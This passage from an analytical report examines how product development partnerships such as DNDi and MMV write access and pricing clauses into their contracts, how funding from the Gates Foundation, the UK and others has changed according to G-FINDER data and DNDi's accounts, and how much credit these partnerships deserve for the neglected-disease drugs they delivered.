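Patients or their governments save 55 cents, but the manufacturer earns 5 cents less. A percentage margin therefore gives the manufacturer a reason not to cut costs, or even to overstate them. As remedies, DNDi's later-stage contracts let it audit the calculation, and they can set a maximum price and require the partner to teach its process to another manufacturer that could sell the drug for less without delay or loss of quality. Childs told Cullinan that DNDi negotiates the margin separately for each drug.

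Funders write similar clauses into their grants. Unitaid, which pays for health products for poor countries, limits the manufacturer's mark-up to a figure in a plan attached to the grant agreement (Unitaid, 2020). The agreement's price commitment applies to public buyers supplying low- and middle-income countries, so a patient who buys from a private pharmacy may not benefit.

Some price commitments also expire. According to DNDi's policy report, the affordability rules of EDCTP3, a European Union programme for clinical trials, last for four years after a project ends. If an EDCTP3 project had ended with the final patient visit in acoziborole's main trial, the commitment would have expired about a year and a half before the drug received a favourable European opinion, and even longer before patients could get it.

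### Supply and publication

A company can honour a price clause and still leave patients without the drug, if it never registers the drug in their country or makes too little of it. Recommendations published by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, therefore urge the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to make registration, supply and distribution binding commitments in its licences. Partnerships can also be bound by clauses of this kind when they license inventions from the NIH. Its *Model License Agreement for Use by Non-Profits*, meant for nonprofits that want to develop an NIH invention, can oblige the licensee to sublicense or surrender its rights in particular countries, depending on its diligence there.

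DNDi relies heavily on having more than one possible manufacturer. A non-exclusive licence legally allows a second manufacturer, but a patent rarely contains everything a factory needs to know. The contracts therefore also provide for technology transfer, in which the first manufacturer hands over its methods and helps the second to use them.

DNDi commits itself to publishing the results of every study, including those that fail, in open-access journals. MMV is equally open at the start of research, and has given scientists a set of compounds called the Malaria Box on condition that they share their data publicly. Later, the partners share information freely with each other but not outside the partnership.

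The contracts themselves are harder to see. DNDi published its model agreements in 2023 and says that every agreement it has signed with an industrial partner contains clauses on affordability and access. But a model agreement shows what DNDi asks for, and DNDi's description of its "gold standard" terms includes the words "whenever possible". The public copy of the Entasis contract shows that the company has a duty, but an outsider can't tell how demanding it is because the copy leaves out the names of the additional countries, the amount each would have to contribute and the deadlines for seeking approval.

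### If the company walks away

Companies drop projects for reasons such as a merger, a new strategy or a shortage of cash. When this happens, MMV's contracts either transfer the patent to MMV or give it an exclusive, royalty-free, worldwide licence to use the compound against malaria, which it can pass on to another company. If a partner loses interest or breaks its promises on price or access, DNDi's model agreements give DNDi the rights it needs to continue and require the partner to complete a technology transfer.

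Without such a clause, a funder's main recourse is to stop paying. According to DNDi's policy report, this protects the money the funder hasn't yet spent but gives it no right to use what it has already paid for. Some governments have therefore kept "march-in rights", which let them license an invention to someone else. The Indian Council of Medical Research, one of DNDi's founders, can do this if not enough of a product is available at a reasonable price or if the licensee hasn't brought it to market within two years.

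### Fexinidazole and Sanofi

DNDi started the fexinidazole project and ran the clinical trials, while Sanofi handled manufacturing and registration. TB Alliance's *New Report Reveals that R&D Partnerships Serving Neglected Communities have Produced Dozens* (2021) describes the drug as the first entirely oral cure for sleeping sickness. Sanofi gave up hardly any sales by agreeing to supply it on generous terms, because there was no paying market for it.

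The project did, however, produce something of commercial value: a priority review voucher. The FDA can award one when it approves a new drug for certain neglected diseases. The holder can use the voucher to get a faster review of another drug, or sell it. Reaching the market a few months sooner may be worth a great deal to a company with a potential bestseller.

DNDi's contract entitled it to a share of the voucher for fexinidazole. DNDi valued that share at €39 million in its accounts and received the final €28.3 million in February 2025. Its total income for 2025, excluding the voucher, was €48.5 million. Congress designed the voucher as an incentive for companies, but much of the reward went to a nonprofit. DNDi's policy rules out financing itself from patent revenue, because royalties would make its drugs more expensive. The voucher money didn't make fexinidazole more expensive, because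 it didn't come from sales of the drug.

Other partnerships could copy the clause, but they couldn't easily budget around it. A voucher arrives only after a drug is approved, so it can't pay for the earlier research unless someone lends against it. Its price also depends on how many companies want one.

### Malaria medicines with Novartis

MMV's work with Novartis started from the company's own drug, Coartem, a combination of artemether and lumefantrine. Novartis launched it in 1999, the year MMV opened, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novartis' malaria drug for babies wins world-first approval*. The two organizations then adapted it for children as Coartem Dispersible, which followed in 2009. The sweetened tablet dissolves in water, so a small child doesn't have to swallow a bitter pill.

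The smallest babies still got adjusted doses of tablets meant for older children. Novartis and MMV developed Coartem Baby, which dissolves in breast milk, for infants weighing 2 to 5 kilograms. Swiss TPH's *Swissmedic approves first malaria treatment for newborns* reports that the Swiss regulator approved it through a procedure intended to speed up authorization in eight African countries. Novartis plans to supply it on a "largely not-for-profit basis", according to Bloomberg's *Novartis Wins Approval for First Malaria Medicine for Babies*. WHO has since prequalified it, according to Salud y Fármacos' *La OMS ha precalificado a Coartem® Baby* (2026). Prequalification is a quality check that international agencies rely on when they buy medicines.

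Reformulating Coartem carried fairly little scientific risk, but the next project was much harder. Malaria parasites are becoming resistant to artemisinins, the group of drugs that includes artemether, so doctors need a treatment that works without them. Novartis screened 2.3 million compounds and found ganaplacide, which belongs to a new chemical class. Few nonprofits could have searched on that scale. Novartis and MMV combined ganaplacide with lumefantrine in a treatment called GanLum, which patients take once a day for three days.

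The Phase III trial, KALUMA, took place in 12 African countries. Sharma (2025), in *Novartis declares positive results from phase III study for new malaria treatment*, reports that GanLum cured 97.4% of patients and the standard treatment cured 94.0%. Among patients who followed the trial's protocol, the rates were 99.2% and 96.7%. These figures exclude new infections that patients caught after treatment. The trial was designed to show that GanLum was no worse than the standard treatment, and it did. The comparison gives less evidence of how well GanLum will work where resistance is widespread, which is where doctors will need it most.

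Swiss TPH's *Promising Non-Artemisinin Malaria Drug Succeeds in Phase III Trial* (2025) calls GanLum the first combination without an artemisinin to get this far in more than 20 years. EDCTP's *KALUMA trial confirms safety and efficacy of next-generation malaria therapy* says that Novartis is seeking regulatory approval, and that the FDA has granted the drug orphan drug status and Fast Track status, which is meant to speed up development and review.

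### Why companies take part

The two cases suggest that a partnership's bargaining position depends on who has already done the work. DNDi brought fexinidazole to Sanofi, whereas Novartis discovered ganaplacide itself and had more to lose from a bad deal. A partnership that arrives late may have to agree to royalties, as DNDi did for the first time with ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug. Presidio Pharmaceuticals had taken the drug as far as Phase III before negotiations began in 2015. DNDi got a non-exclusive licence, but the manufacturers that sell the drug pay Presidio 4% or 7% of net sales, depending on the country's income, wherever Presidio holds a patent.

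Companies also benefit in ways that a royalty clause doesn't cover. Lucard and Fonteilles-Drabek mention reputation, goodwill and access to scientific networks. A company may learn something about its own compounds that helps with another disease. Its chemists may be glad to spend part of their time on a drug that could save thousands of children, which makes them easier to recruit and keep. A company that works with African regulators and hospitals today will know them better if those countries become profitable markets.

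Critics can fairly object that donors are subsidizing some of the world's richest companies and improving their image as well. In the Entasis agreement, for example, GARDP and DNDi sponsored the Phase III trial of zoliflodacin, and the results could also support sales in the high-income countries where Entasis kept the rights. If the company would have paid for the trial anyway, the nonprofits' money added little. A company praised for one nonprofit malaria drug may also face fewer questions about what it charges for cancer drugs, and a partnership that needs its compounds may be reluctant to ask them.

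The partnerships reply that the work would not otherwise happen, and that access terms give the public something in return. This is convincing for sleeping sickness, because Sanofi had no rich-country market for fexinidazole that donors could have subsidized by accident. It is less convincing for gonorrhoea and hepatitis C, which are common in rich countries. For those diseases, the answer depends on how much the company would have done alone and how good a price the nonprofit secured. Outsiders can't easily judge either when the contract is confidential. Improving a company's reputation costs donors nothing directly, and a partnership can use the company's wish for a better reputation to get better terms.

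### Companies leaving the field

These contracts depend on there being companies to sign them. In its annual report for 2025, DNDi writes that many large companies have stopped infectious disease research in recent years to pursue more profitable markets, and that others have outsourced essential functions. It doesn't name the companies. Jakobsen and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Novartis had a neglected disease laboratory in Singapore, AstraZeneca had one in India and GSK had one in Spain.

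A termination clause offers limited protection against this trend. It can give a partnership the patent on a drug already in development and require the company to explain how to make it, but it can't require the company to keep screening its compound library for the next drug or to keep employing people who understand parasites. Outsourcing can weaken even the technology transfer, because the people who know how to make the drug may work for a contractor that never signed the agreement. AI safety groups that depend on a developer for access to its models face a similar risk.

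Partnerships can pay to replace some of the company help they lose. Contract laboratories will screen compounds and run animal tests, as they did for acoziborole. But companies have given DNDi much of this help for free, so buying it would take money from trials while donors are cutting their budgets. Experience is harder to replace, since a specialist who moves to cancer research may not come back.

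The withdrawal is uneven, so the partnerships rely more heavily on the companies that remain. Fierce Pharma reports that Novartis has four new malaria medicines in its portfolio, and Sanofi still supplies drugs for sleeping sickness. If Novartis gave up malaria research, MMV's usual contract would let MMV continue developing ganaplacide, but MMV would have to find another company willing to search millions of compounds for a successor.

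## Who funds the partnerships and what G-FINDER shows

Whether donors can make up for the companies' withdrawal depends on how much they give. The best evidence on that comes from G-FINDER, which has surveyed spending on neglected disease research every year since 2007. Impact Global Health, the nonprofit that runs the survey (formerly Policy Cures Research), published the 2023 results in *Smart Decisions* (2025), and some figures for 2024 have come out since.

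### How the survey works

G-FINDER collects figures from government agencies, foundations, companies, universities and the PDPs themselves. It counts only spending that passes a three-stage filter, which Impact Global Health sets with outside experts' help. The filter applies to each type of product as well as to each disease. Research on an HIV drug, for example, counts only if the drug is meant for low- and middle-income countries. The survey covers everything from basic biology to studies of products already on the market. It leaves out the cost of treating patients, routine disease surveillance, advocacy and research on how health systems work.

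To compare years, the survey converts all amounts into US dollars at the prices of the latest year. In cash terms, funders spent almost 4% more in 2023 than in 2022, but prices rose faster, so the adjusted total fell by just under 1%.

Changes in which organizations answer the survey can also distort the totals. Small drug and biotechnology companies reported 22% more spending in 2023, but only because more of them took part. The companies that had also answered the year before cut their spending by nearly half. The survey also gives "participation-adjusted" figures, which follow the same organizations from one year to the next. By that measure, total funding fell by just under 2%.

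Companies' answers are confidential, so G-FINDER publishes only combined figures for large companies and for small ones. Large companies spent $541 million in 2023, 11% less than in 2022 but slightly more than their ten-year average. DNDi complains that many large companies have left infectious disease research, but the totals show little sign of this. The companies that stayed could have made up the difference by spending more.

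The funding figures measure spending rather than products, so a fall in funding doesn't by itself show whether the research succeeded or failed. Funding for vaccines against the main causes of bacterial pneumonia and meningitis dropped from $136 million in 2013 to less than $20 million in 2023, largely because new vaccines had arrived. Companies halved their spending on HIV vaccines in 2023 after a leading candidate failed in two trials.

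The Gates Foundation pays for G-FINDER and is also one of the largest funders it tracks. That is an obvious conflict of interest, although the report describes the foundation's cuts plainly. Impact Global Health also gets core funding from Open Philanthropy, which has been a major funder of AI safety research.

### Where the money goes

Funders spent $4.17 billion on neglected disease research in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak. Governments provided 63% of it, philanthropists 22% and companies 15%. The NIH alone gave $1.83 billion.

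PDP funding fell by 5% in 2023, the fifth fall in a row, to the lowest level the survey has recorded. It was less than half of its 2014 level and more than 60% below its 2008 peak. PDPs probably received about $300 million, or 7% of all neglected disease funding. This estimate is based on two of the survey's findings. The 5% fall was worth $16 million, which implies a total of just over $300 million. The Gates Foundation gave "almost half" of the total, over $100 million more than the UK's $40 million, which is consistent with that estimate.

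Funding for neglected disease research as a whole held up much better, and in 2023 was only 3% below its average for the previous decade. Donors have evidently been giving their money to recipients other than PDPs. The Gates Foundation spent $775 million on neglected disease research in 2023, its most since 2009, yet its grants to PDPs were almost three-quarters below their 2008 peak. Of the $929 million that all philanthropists gave, universities and research institutes received $506 million, PDPs $158 million and small companies a record $152 million.

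The Gates Foundation now gives part of its money to its own organization, the Gates Medical Research Institute, which is testing a tuberculosis vaccine called M72. Late-stage vaccine trials are very expensive, and the foundation apparently preferred to run this one itself.

PDPs are also competing for a shrinking budget for human trials. Spending on clinical development and post-registration studies fell from $1.6 billion in 2018 to $1.07 billion in 2023. Companies accounted for much of the 2018 peak, so spending may not return to that level. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) warns that many candidates are reaching the costly clinical stage just as donors cut back. PATH is a nonprofit that develops health products with donor money, so it has an interest in the matter, but the problem is real. In the earlier example of a drug portfolio, Phase III accounted for more than half the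 cost of each approval.

Total funding fell again in 2024, by nearly $97 million, or about 2%, according to PATH. Anderson reports from the G-FINDER data that the Gates Foundation cut its grants to PDPs by nearly a quarter that year, while the UK raised its own by 55%. If the foundation gave about $145 million in 2023, it cut around $35 million, and the UK's increase of $22 million would have made up for a little under two-thirds of that.

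### Dependence on a few donors

The Gates Foundation and the UK together provided roughly 60% of PDP funding in 2023. The 2024 changes probably left their joint share about the same but made the partnerships more dependent on the UK, which is cutting its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The UK has made a sudden cut before, reducing its PDP funding by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2021.

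The UK's current grants provide some temporary protection. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), the British ministry responsible for aid, held an international competition in 2024 and chose ten organizations, including MMV, the TB Alliance and DNDi. FCDO's *New funding for Global Health Product Development Partnerships* (2026) reports that all the grants run until March 2028.

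Other governments give much less, and some give irregularly. Germany's research ministry paid PDPs $22 million in 2018 and $4 million in 2023. Anderson reports that it is now dividing €50 million among five of them over six years, an average of less than €2 million each a year. Australia paid nothing in 2023 because one round of PDP grants had ended and the next had not begun. The new round is worth $75 million between 2024 and 2028, but partnerships with Australian funding still had to pay their staff during the gap.

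Funding is also concentrated among a few recipients. In 2023, MMV received 22% of all PDP funding and IAVI, which develops vaccines against HIV and other diseases, received 20%. Two other recipients, the International Vaccine Institute and FHI 360, which is part of an HIV prevention trials network, each lost at least half of their funding in one year.

PATH wants African governments to pay for more of the research so that it depends less on donors in London or Seattle. Governments of low- and middle-income countries spent $113 million on neglected disease research in 2023, and India accounted for $89 million of that. But 77% of the total went to basic and early-stage research and only 6% to clinical development. To replace the donors who pay for trials, these governments would need to spend far more overall and put a larger share into clinical development.

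### DNDi's accounts

DNDi's audited accounts for 2025 show how these pressures affect one organization. The accounts separate core funding, which DNDi can spend on any part of its work, from earmarked funding, which donors tie to particular projects.

| € million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core income | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Earmarked income | 37.3 | 27.7 |
| Other income | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Total income | 57.1 | 48.5 |
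| Spending on research and access | 48.8 | 37.8 |
| Other spending | 16.9 | 15.2 |
| Reserves at the end of the year | 41.5 | 37.0 |

Income fell by 15% and spending on research and access by 23%. Core funding rose from 28% to 35% of income, mainly because earmarked income fell by €9.6 million, while core income grew by €1.2 million.

The figures exaggerate how much donors withdrew. DNDi records a grant as income when it reaches the milestones in the agreement, so income and spending both fall when a project finishes. More than half of the fall in research and access spending came from projects that bring finished treatments to patients, where spending dropped from €9.6 million to €3.4 million. Some of that work had probably ended.

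Other changes were clearly cuts. In 2025 the Gates Foundation reduced a grant for work on river blindness and related worm diseases from $8.2 million to $2 million. DNDi had already restructured in 2024, which cost €1.6 million. Excluding that cost, it spent about 10% less on its employees in 2025 than in 2024.

DNDi has covered the gap from its reserves. It spent €8.6 million more than its income in 2024 and €4.4 million more in 2025. Exchange-rate gains of €4 million reduced the 2024 loss, but DNDi can't count on them. The €37 million left in reserves would pay for about eight months of work at the 2025 rate. Most of it is in a security reserve of €22.5 million and an investment reserve of €8.5 million. DNDi drew €3.5 million from the investment reserve in 2025. At that pace, the investment reserve would run out around mid-2028.

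DNDi's cash in the bank rose by €15.4 million in 2025 despite the loss, because it received the last of its voucher money. The increase is misleading because DNDi had already counted that money as income in earlier years.

DNDi lists "donor exit" first among its key risks. It writes that donors are turning towards health security, technology and products that can reach large numbers of people. The French Development Agency has committed €24.3 million since DNDi began and the Norwegian government €7.4 million, but neither contributed in 2025 or has promised anything for later years. An NIH grant brought in €1.9 million in 2025, and DNDi has no US government money committed after that.

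DNDi depends much less on the Gates Foundation than PDPs do as a group. The foundation provided 8% of its income in 2025, compared with 19% from the UK and 15% from Germany. But almost all of DNDi's core funding came from the UK, the Netherlands, Switzerland and MSF, and the UK's €9.4 million was more than half. The accounts show €11.4 million of UK money left to spend after 2025. If this has to last until the grant ends in March 2028, that is about €5 million a year, little more than half the 2025 amount.

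### What earmarking does to a portfolio

Core and earmarked funding pay for very different things. DNDi reports what it spent each donor's contribution on in 2025. The table compares the UK, which gives core funding, with the Gates Foundation, which funds named projects.

| What the money paid for, € million | UK | Gates Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage trials, registration and access | 0.3 | 2.6 |
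| Preclinical work and early trials | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Discovery | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shared staff, regional offices, policy, fundraising and management | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.4 | 3.8 |

The Gates Foundation paid for half of the work on acoziborole in 2025, while the UK paid for about 3% of it. A minister who wanted to announce a new cure would get more credit from an earmarked grant like the foundation's. But the project also needed people to plan trials, deal with regulators and run the office in Kinshasa, and core donors paid for much of that. If every donor earmarked its money, DNDi would have to charge these costs to individual projects or do without them. Discovery would suffer too, because donors can't earmark a grant for a compound that nobody has found yet. Some earmarked grants support discovery, including money from Japan, but core funding lets DNDi start on a disease before a donor has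 chosen it.

Earmarking also prevents a partnership from moving money between projects. Suppose a partnership has five projects and expects each to cost €4 million. One has trouble recruiting patients and needs €6 million, while another fails early and needs only €2 million. With €20 million of core funding, the partnership can pay for everything. With five separate grants of €4 million, one trial stops for lack of €2 million while €2 million from another grant goes unused. The partnership can ask the donor to move the money, but the donor may refuse, or take six months to agree.

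Earmarking weakens the incentive to stop a bad project. In the earlier example, a partnership that dropped a doomed drug after Phase I saved €38 million, which it could spend on better candidates. If the money is earmarked, the savings may go back to the donor. Managers could then lose their jobs by reporting honestly that the drug is failing, or keep their funding for another two years by finding a reason for one more trial. Scientific advisers can resist this pressure, but it's better to avoid creating it.

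A Swiss foundation gave DNDi money to buy offices in Geneva, to be shared with GARDP. The purchase fell through in September 2025, after DNDi had spent almost €800,000 that it could not recover. The donor let DNDi charge the loss to the grant and gave it until the end of 2027 to find another building. In a year when research and access spending fell by €11 million, DNDi held nearly €10 million that it could use only for an office. The gift may still be worthwhile, since owning an office saves rent, but DNDi would probably not have chosen to spend the money on an office that year.

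In-kind contributions are often even less flexible. Partners declared €16 million of them in 2025, up from €9.3 million, but €14 million of that was for visceral leishmaniasis, the form that attacks the internal organs. DNDi can't put laboratory time donated for leishmaniasis toward a trial in Chagas disease.

Each earmarked grant also brings its own reports and deadlines. Switzerland's development agency provided €1.9 million in 2025 through one core grant. The European Union provided €4.3 million through 12 separate awards, the smallest worth €7,209 that year. Even a simple report can use up a noticeable part of that amount. A South Korean fund supported work on the worm drug oxfendazole through two grants, each tied to a different Korean partner.

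Some donors pay only after they receive reports. At the end of 2025 donors owed DNDi €8.7 million, €3.9 million more than a year earlier, mainly because four five-year grants from one donor had ended and that donor was waiting for audit reports. DNDi had already done the work, so it was in effect lending the donor money. It needs reserves to cover these delays as well as emergencies. DNDi also has to collect reports from the groups it pays, and it had set money aside in case three of them did not deliver them.

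Donors still have good reasons to earmark. A parliament may agree to pay for a sleeping sickness trial but refuse to give the same amount to an organization in Geneva to spend as it likes. Earmarking also protects donors from managers who are too fond of a weak project, since a PDP has no paying customers to tell it that it has made a mistake. Some of this money would not be available without the conditions. A Korean research fund, for example, presumably has to show that it helps Korean institutions.

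Donors can compromise by funding a portfolio of projects. Germany's research ministry gave DNDi €10 million for a group of projects from July 2025 to November 2027. A grant like this can let managers shift money from a failing drug to a promising one while the donor still knows roughly what it is funding. Portfolio funding is probably the best arrangement for a donor that doesn't trust a partnership enough to give core funding, but it works only if another donor pays for the shared staff.

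### Should donors let some partnerships close?

On 11 October 2026, MMV co-hosted a session on the future of PDPs at the World Health Summit in Berlin. Veronika von Messling, who is in charge of health and life sciences at Germany's research ministry, told the partnerships they were "an amazingly good deal". According to Anderson, she then warned them that funders could no longer guarantee their survival, an idea Anderson's headline describes as "natural selection". The partnerships had come to rely on an unspoken promise that a good PDP would always find money somehow, and von Messling did not think donors could keep it.

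The ministry supplied only about 1% of PDP funding in 2023, so it can't decide the partnerships' future by itself, but larger donors face the same choice. *Shaping the Global Health Architecture and Ending Diseases of Poverty*, the programme for the World Health Summit session, says that funders are calling for downsizing and mergers. According to the programme, the partnerships respond that such measures "could undermine the specialized, access-oriented innovation" that neglected diseases need, because private investors have too little incentive to step in. The programme also says that the PDP model does need to change in some areas.

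The case for closures starts with a shortage of money. Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024 Executive summary* (2025) argues that funders have to set priorities because nothing is likely to raise enough money for every need. Donors who spread a smaller budget evenly may leave a dozen organizations that can each afford an office and a fundraising team but not a Phase III trial. DNDi alone spent €2.9 million on fundraising in 2025, and part of that must have gone into competing with other PDPs for the same donors. Guaranteeing survival would also remove one of the few pressures on a weak partnership to improve.

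The comparison with natural selection has a serious flaw, though. When a drug company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell a promising compound to another company that hopes to profit from it, but a half-developed drug for sleeping sickness has no such buyer. If DNDi closed, another nonprofit would have to take over its compounds, licences and trial data, and somebody would have to pay it to do so. Even then, the hospitals and health officials who have worked with DNDi for 20 years might not keep working together.

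Donors are also a poor substitute for customers because they don't use the medicines they fund. A partnership can survive by working on a disease that worries rich countries, or by being good at writing applications. Funding for research on trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness, fell to zero in 2023 after averaging $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021. Probably each donor preferred to fund something else, and nobody decided that the world should stop this research.

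Supporters of neglected disease research often cite an estimate that each dollar invested in it returns $405 to society. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* explains that the estimate covers products from the past 20 years and others expected by 2040. Even if the estimate is right, it is an average for the whole field, and a large part of it depends on products that don't exist yet. It supports spending more on the research, but it can't show which partnership should get the next million dollars, or whether any partnership would use the money better than a university or a small company.

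Mergers would avoid some of the losses from closing a partnership, but they would save less than donors might hope. DNDi spent €5 million on general management and administration in 2025, including the loss on the office. No merger could eliminate all of that spending, and even doing so would have saved less than the €8.6 million fall in DNDi's income that year. Sharing regulatory and manufacturing staff, as DNDi has begun to do with MMV and GARDP, offers some of the same savings with less disruption.

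Donors can reasonably refuse to promise that every PDP will survive, but they should still compare the partnerships' drug candidates before they withdraw, tell one another their plans, and set aside money to move the good candidates elsewhere. A competition like the UK's is better than a series of separate exits, because the donor at least has to compare the alternatives. The next such decision will come soon, since the UK's ten grants end in March 2028, a few months before DNDi's investment reserve is due to run out.

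## What the partnerships have delivered

Donors will have to decide which partnerships to keep funding before the UK's grants end in March 2028, and they now have more than 20 years of results to judge by. They can count the products fairly easily, but it is much harder to work out how many would have appeared without the partnerships.

### The forecast of 2005

Moran made a forecast that can be checked against later results. At the end of 2004 there were 63 drug projects for neglected diseases, and partnerships ran 47 of them. Two drugs were awaiting registration and 18 products were in human trials, half of them in Phase III. Assuming enough funding and normal failure rates, Moran expected these projects alone to produce eight or nine new drugs within five years, six or seven of them from partnerships.

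Such a forecast multiplies the number of drugs at each stage by an assumed success rate. For new molecules, Pedrique and colleagues assumed that 65% of drugs in Phase III would pass and 95% of those would win registration. At those rates, nine Phase III drugs would yield 5.6 registrations and the two drugs awaiting registration would add 1.9, for a total of 7.5. One or two drugs from earlier trials might also finish in time.

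*Keeping the Promise* (2021), by a coalition of 12 PDPs, counts nine products from 2000 to 2009. This count is a poor test of the forecast because it starts five years too early and includes vaccines and diagnostics as well as drugs. It also leaves out organizations that had closed or merged.

Partnerships delivered at least five drugs between 2005 and 2009, according to individual records. The Institute for OneWorld Health, a nonprofit in San Francisco, registered paromomycin for visceral leishmaniasis in India in 2006. DNDi delivered two malaria combinations, one in 2007 and one in 2008, and NECT in 2009. MMV and Novartis launched Coartem Dispersible that same year. Moran's forecast of the number of drugs was therefore about right, or slightly optimistic.

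All five were old drugs in a new combination, form or use. Moran had classed 49% of partnership projects as "breakthrough" research, meaning new compounds that attack a parasite or microbe in a new way, but none of these compounds reached patients in those five years. Moran had also warned that such projects fail more often.

One of the two drugs awaiting registration in 2004 was rectal artesunate, an emergency treatment for severe malaria. It seemed to be months from approval but took more than a decade. *Evaluation PDP III Fund 2015-2021* (Spit, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, lists MMV's version among the products registered between 2015 and 2021.

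### How many products there are now

The coalition counts 66 products for 2010 to 2020, compared with nine in the decade before. Most of its members started around 2000 and drugs take more than ten years to develop, so a jump was likely. By April 2023 the total since 2010 was 79. DNDi's annual report for 2025 still gives "more than 79", so nobody seems to have updated the count for three years. The count leaves out recent products such as acoziborole.

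DNDi also writes that these products have reached 2.4 billion people, which would be nearly a third of the world's population. The coalition's documents are inconsistent about what this number counts. Its press release, *Amid Unprecedented Challenges, PDPs Continue to Develop and Deliver Lifesaving New Medical* (2023), counts 2.4 billion "treatments, tests, and other health tools". Its fact sheet from the same year, *PDPs Continue to Keep the Promise* (2023), counts 2.4 billion people, but notes that the partnerships often have incomplete data. The difference is large, because a child in a malaria area may need several treatments a year. The figure was also 2.4 billion in 2021, before the last 13 products arrived. It is safer to treat it as a rough count of deliveries.

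The *Infectious Disease R&D Tracker* from Policy Cures Research (now Impact Global Health) covers products from all developers. It lists 979 products approved for neglected diseases since 1999. Of these, 812 are diagnostics, including 274 tests for dengue alone, and the other 167 are drugs, vaccines, insecticides and other products. A year earlier, the same organization had published a total of 183 approved products. The difference is too large to be one year's approvals, so the two totals must follow different counting rules, probably mainly for diagnostic tests.

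Dividing 79 by either total would not give the partnerships' share, because the count of 79 starts 11 years later and includes tests for COVID-19, which the tracker doesn't treat as a neglected disease.

The tracker also lists 799 candidates in development as of February 2025. That is 6% more than in 2023, but 2% fewer after allowing for a change in how the organization counts diagnostics. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV account for 408 of them, while eight of the 22 diseases have fewer than ten candidates each. The PDPs' own portfolio shrank from more than 375 candidates in 2021 to nearly 300 in 2023. New launches account for only about 13 of this decline of roughly 75, so the partnerships must have dropped, handed over or reclassified most of the others.

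### What counts as a product

The totals combine very different achievements.

| Kind of product | Example | Partnership | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New molecule | Pretomanid, for drug-resistant tuberculosis | TB Alliance | A compound that had never been a medicine |
| New combination | Artesunate–amodiaquine, for malaria | DNDi | Two existing drugs in a single tablet |
| Child formulation | Benznidazole for children with Chagas disease | DNDi | A suitable dose for a child |
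| Vaccine | MenAfriVac, against meningitis | Meningitis Vaccine Project | A vaccine designed for epidemics in Africa |
| Diagnostic | GeneXpert, for tuberculosis | FIND | Detects the disease and resistance to a key drug |

This affects, for example, the Dutch evaluation's count of 12 registered products. Five are diagnostics, including two for COVID-19. MMV's combination of pyronaridine and artesunate appears twice, once as tablets and once as granules for children. Four are new molecules: fexinidazole, pretomanid, the malaria drug tafenoquine, and dapivirine, which women use in a vaginal ring to protect themselves from HIV.

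The easier products came first. *Evaluation of the Product Development Partnerships (PDP) funding activities* (Boulton, Meredith and colleagues, 2015), which the British and German governments commissioned and published, describes DNDi's first six treatments as "low-hanging fruit" because they all reused or combined existing drugs. DNDi agreed that the next ones would be harder. It has since delivered two new molecules for sleeping sickness, so its early record was a poor guide to what it could do later.

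A product that is easy to develop can still be very useful. DNDi's artesunate–amodiaquine gave African malaria programmes a cheaper alternative to Novartis's combination. A new molecule for a disease with a few hundred patients a year is a greater scientific achievement but will save fewer lives.

### How much credit the partnerships deserve

Pretomanid is a good case for the partnerships. The American company Chiron owned the compound but did not want to develop it fully. The TB Alliance took over and paid contractors to do the work, without a company as its development partner. No other organization was trying to develop the drug, though one might have eventually.

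Most products have more contributors than this. Chemists at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a US military laboratory, discovered tafenoquine decades before GSK and MMV brought it to registration in 2018. American taxpayers, GSK's shareholders and MMV's donors could each claim, perhaps correctly, that the drug would not exist without them. Adding up their claims would then count each life the drug saved three times.

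This kind of double counting does happen. *Measuring the impact of global research and development investment* (Christen, Audibert and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many lives MMV's products have saved. It gives MMV full credit for artesunate–amodiaquine and artesunate–mefloquine, the malaria combinations that DNDi delivered in 2007 and 2008, before it stopped working on malaria. Boulton and colleagues count both combinations among DNDi's achievements.

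The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe a world without PDPs. *Keeping the Promise* describes their products as "solutions that would otherwise not exist", but the partnerships wrote it themselves. Spit and colleagues state that an evaluation like theirs cannot establish what would have happened without the partnerships.

Moran tried to get around this by comparing past projects. Companies working alone had developed 13 drugs for neglected diseases, and only one, the worm drug albendazole, was both useful and widely available in poor countries. Most of the others were too expensive or were unsuitable, for example because they needed infusions or were not approved for young children. Of eight projects in which companies worked with a WHO-based programme, three had a major effect on health, including ivermectin for river blindness. The comparison favours partnerships, but it is small,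 and the WHO programme may have joined the projects that already looked most useful to poor patients.

In many cases a partnership probably made a product arrive sooner. Boulton and colleagues write that the idea behind NECT already existed, and that DNDi got it finished quickly. Suppose a new drug saves 10,000 lives a year for 20 years, and a company or university would have produced it five years later without the partnership. The drug saves 200,000 lives, but the partnership is responsible for only the 50,000 saved in the first five years. Published estimates nearly always use the product's total effect.

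Without DNDi, new drugs for sleeping sickness might have taken a very long time to arrive, because no company stood to make money from them. The wait for malaria drugs without MMV might have been much shorter, since Novartis was already selling its own combination before it worked with MMV. PDPs therefore deserve most of the credit for drugs like acoziborole, and a smaller share for products that had a paying market or belonged to a company keen to develop them.

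### The $405 estimate

Policy Cures Research's *The Impact of Global Health R&D* (2024) estimates that each dollar of this research returns $405. That is roughly the predicted net benefit of $49.7 trillion divided by about $123 billion of research spending since 1994. The model counts the benefits of new products between 2000 and 2040, and predicts that by 2040 these products will have saved 40.7 million lives and prevented 2.83 billion DALYs.

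Most of that depends on the value assigned to a life. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Policy Cures Research uses this kind of full social value for each year of life, and acknowledges that counting only what a person would have earned would have given a lower return. Its totals imply a value of about $17,600 per DALY.

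Poor people can pay less to avoid risks, so economists usually scale the value of a life down with income. The result depends heavily on how steeply they do so. If the American value is $10 million, then in a country with one-thirtieth of American income, an elasticity of 1.2 gives a value of $10 million ÷ 30^1.2, or about $169,000. An elasticity of 1.5 gives about $61,000 for saving the same child with the same drug. Many people also object to valuing a child in Malawi below a child in Ohio at all, and that objection applies to either elasticity.

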